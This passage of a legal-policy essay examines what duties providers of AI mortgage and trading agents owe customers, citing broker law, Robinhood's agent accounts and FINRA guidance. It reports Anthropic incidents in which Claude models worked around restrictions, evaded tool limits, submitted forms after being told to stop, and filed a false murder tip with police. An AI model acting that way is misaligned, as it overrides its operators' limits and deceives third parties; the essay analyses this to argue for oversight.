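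Errors are easier to find when one agent repeats them across customers. If the agent makes a particular mistake in 1% of applications, testers who submit 300 varied applications have about a 95% chance of seeing it. Those 300 tests cover every customer, because all of them use the same agent. Testing 5,000 separate brokers as thoroughly would take 1.5 million applications. This assumes that the testers would recognise the mistake and that the agent treats their applications like real ones.

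### What operators can see

The provider can carry out a broker's duties only if it can find out what its agent is doing. Some of the best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes Claude models exploiting a flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, working around restrictions on data and evading the limits of a tool for fetching webpages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

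In one test, Anthropic had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July 2026 the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page did not describe the perpetrator. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) explains that the company had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms.

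Anthropic had a record of the tip but did not notice it until 28 September, 72 days later. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company had started reviewing old transcripts in July, beginning with cybersecurity tests and leaving those it considered lower-risk until last. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October. No detective had acted on the tip because it had gone to a spam folder, but the police called the delay "unacceptable". Novaknown fairly observes that the police spam filter kept the impact minimal and that nothing on Anthropic's side caught the tip.

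Anthropic was unusually well placed to notice the problem because it ran the model, wrote the instructions, kept the transcripts and had no customer's privacy to consider. The provider of a mortgage agent would often know less, especially if customers reached the agent through another company's app.

Despite the delay, operators may still be able to monitor their agents to some extent. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts while investigating other incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. An operator that keeps good records can search them once it knows what to look for, but it is much harder to notice an unexpected kind of mistake in time to prevent harm.

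Some of a broker's duties are easier to automate than others. Submitting an application and paying a fee are separate actions, so software can stop the agent before either one and wait for the borrower's approval. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program with a similar design, which looks for models trying to escape a testing environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. A bad recommendation is harder to catch because it may look the same as a good one. The provider would have to find such errors by testing the agent and reviewing a sample of its work, much as a brokerage manager reviews files.

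Telling the agent to wait for approval is less reliable than preventing it from continuing without approval. In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the final step. Several times the model submitted the form anyway, expecting another confirmation page. If a mortgage agent did this, the lender might run a credit check that other lenders could see, for a loan the borrower had not yet chosen.

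After finding these problems, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". This is a good precedent for the mortgage agent. If the provider can't yet supervise an agent that submits applications, it should not let the agent submit them, because the borrower needs the protection just as much.

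### Applying a duty or extending it

A court applies a duty when a statute's wording already covers the agent's work, and extends it when the reasons for the duty fit the work but the wording does not. British law already regulates advising on mortgages and arranging them, so a court that held the mortgage agent's provider to a broker's duties would mostly be applying existing law. It is unclear, however, whether a general-purpose AI company gives mortgage advice "by way of business".

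Courts can also use the law of negligence, as the Canadian tribunal did when Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger. But only legislators, or a regulator they empower, can create a licensing system, require insurance or set capital requirements that rise with the number of users. These protections matter more when errors are repeated. Judges can probably provide the duty of care, but they can't ensure that anyone has the money to compensate half a million borrowers.

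A regulator can avoid most of the fair notice problem by announcing its interpretation and applying it only to later conduct. In the United States, the regulator may still lose in court, as the SEC did with its dealer rule.

### Agents that trade for customers

American brokers have begun to let customers' AI agents trade shares, and regulators have mostly relied on existing rules. In May 2026 the brokerage app Robinhood announced a separate account for agent trading, according to Bloomberg Law's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). The customer connects another company's agent and deposits money, and the agent can trade only with that money. The customer can approve each trade or let the agent act alone.

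The separate account is a sensible protection because it limits how much an agent can lose, but it does less for privacy. LexBlog notes that a connected agent can read the account numbers, balances and transactions of all the customer's Robinhood accounts.

Robinhood's terms treat the agent's investment decisions as the customer's own, and the customer assumes all the risk of its trades. Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* reports that the company also says it does not control, supervise or audit the agents. An American broker that recommends a share to an ordinary investor must act in that investor's best interest. But Robinhood can say it recommended nothing, and the agent's developer can say it only makes software. LexBlog's lawyers consider it unsettled whether such an agent gives investment advice in the legal sense. If it does, the adviser could be the developer, the platform or the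 firm that licenses the tool to users.

This is another case of unbundling. Robinhood's terms can affect what its customers may claim from it, but they can't determine what it owes under securities law. Robinhood's lack of control over the agents is also partly its own choice, because it built the connection and could refuse agents that fail a safety test. Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, raises the possibility that a broker implies approval of a particular agent by supporting it.

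Carolan also identifies a conflict of interest. A broker that charges for each transaction may earn more from an agent that trades day and night than from a human customer. This conflict is similar to the one created by the referral payment in the mortgage case, although the broker earns money from the number of trades rather than from a particular recommendation.

One proposal is for firms to carry out "know your agent" checks, modelled on those banks make on new customers. The firm would establish whom the agent acts for, what it may do, how that authority is documented, what records exist and who is liable. A broker could collect most of this information when the customer connects the agent. But the check can record who is liable only if a contract or the law has already settled that.

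The SEC and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises American brokers, have both said that a firm's obligations stay the same when it uses generative AI, according to Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025). Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, which FINRA posted in January 2026, lists the risks FINRA sees in AI agents, such as exceeding their authority and reasoning in ways that are difficult to trace. It created no new requirements and described the existing rules as "intended to be technology neutral". FINRA has recommended that brokers add safeguards, track what agents do and work out where they need human oversight, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. In December 2026 FINRA pressed brokers to tighten their controls on AI, as Almazora's *FINRA oversight report puts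 AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (2026) reports.

A rule that keeps a broker's duties the same works well when the broker uses AI to advise its customers, because it already owes them duties. The rule is less helpful to Robinhood customers who bring their own agents. If Robinhood did not recommend the trade, the rule may leave nobody responsible for the recommendation.

On 23 June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) and six other House Democrats wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins about the responsibilities of brokers and the accountability of AI developers. Orrick (2026) reports that they asked whether existing securities laws are sufficient or Congress needs to act. They also urged the SEC to return to its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software, which it withdrew in 2025. That proposal dealt mainly with technology that brokers and advisers used, so the SEC would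 probably have to widen it to cover customers' own AI agents.

### The mortgage agent under five tests

The answer to the borrower's complaint depends on which test a court or regulator uses. In the table's scenario, the provider calls itself a technology company and is not authorised as a mortgage broker. Under every test, the lender keeps its own duties, such as checking that the borrower can afford the loan.

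| Test | What the provider would owe | Where the test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Only what any seller of software owes, because it does not have a broker's status | Nobody has to answer for the recommendation |
| Listed acts | Suitable advice and disclosure of the £400, because advising and arranging are on the list | The provider may not do these things "by way of business", or may split them among several companies |
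| Resemblance | A broker's duties of care and loyalty, because the borrower received a broker's service | Courts have little guidance on which differences matter |
| Control | Care in making the recommendation, because it decides how the agent compares loans | If the court treats the service as lending, the provider owes nothing, because the lender sets the terms |
| Decisional weight | Care and an explanation, because the agent chose the loan and applied for it | The answer may vary with how closely each borrower checks the agent's work |

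The listed-acts test gives the best answer here. It puts duties on the provider for both the bad advice and the hidden payment, and the provider could have read the list before launching the product. Its main weakness is the uncertainty about "by way of business", which the FCA could reduce by publishing guidance.

The control test worked in the Uber case because the disputed service was clearly the ride. It is less useful in the mortgage case, where the lender controls the loan and the provider controls the recommendation. The court has to decide whether the complaint is about the loan or the recommendation before it can use the test.

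Now suppose the lender pays the provider nothing, and the borrower pays only £20 a month for general use of the agent. Then suppose the agent also can't apply for loans or make payments, so it recommends a loan and the borrower fills in the form. The next table shows whether the provider would still owe a broker's duty to recommend with care.

| Test | Original case | No referral payment | No payment and no power to apply |
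|---|---|---|---|
| Form | No | No | No |
| Listed acts | Probably | Less certain | Doubtful |
| Resemblance | Yes | Yes | Less certain |
| Control | Probably | Probably | Less certain |
| Decisional weight | Yes | Yes | Depends on the borrower |

Without the referral payment, the provider has a better argument that mortgage advice is not its business, so the listed-acts test gives a less certain answer. Yet the borrower still faces the £6,000 charge. The payment matters for the duty of loyalty because it gives the provider a reason to favour some lenders. It should matter much less for the duty of care, which protects people from mistakes an adviser can make without a conflict of interest.

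If the agent cannot apply for the mortgage, it no longer arranges it, and only advice remains on the list. The service now looks more like a comparison website, although few comparison websites read a customer's bank statements and name a single loan. The recommendation may still determine which loan most borrowers choose, if they follow it. The provider could measure this by showing some borrowers the 40 loans without a recommendation and comparing their choices with those of borrowers who received one.

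The borrower has also gained some protection, because a person who fills in the form themselves may notice the early repayment charge. An agent that can't submit anything can't apply for the wrong loan or pay a fee without permission. These are good reasons to impose extra duties on agents that act, such as a mandatory pause before each payment.

They are weaker reasons to exempt agents that only advise. In this case the mistake came before the application, when the agent failed to ask whether the borrower might move, so a borrower who trusted the recommendation and filled in the form themselves would owe the same £6,000.
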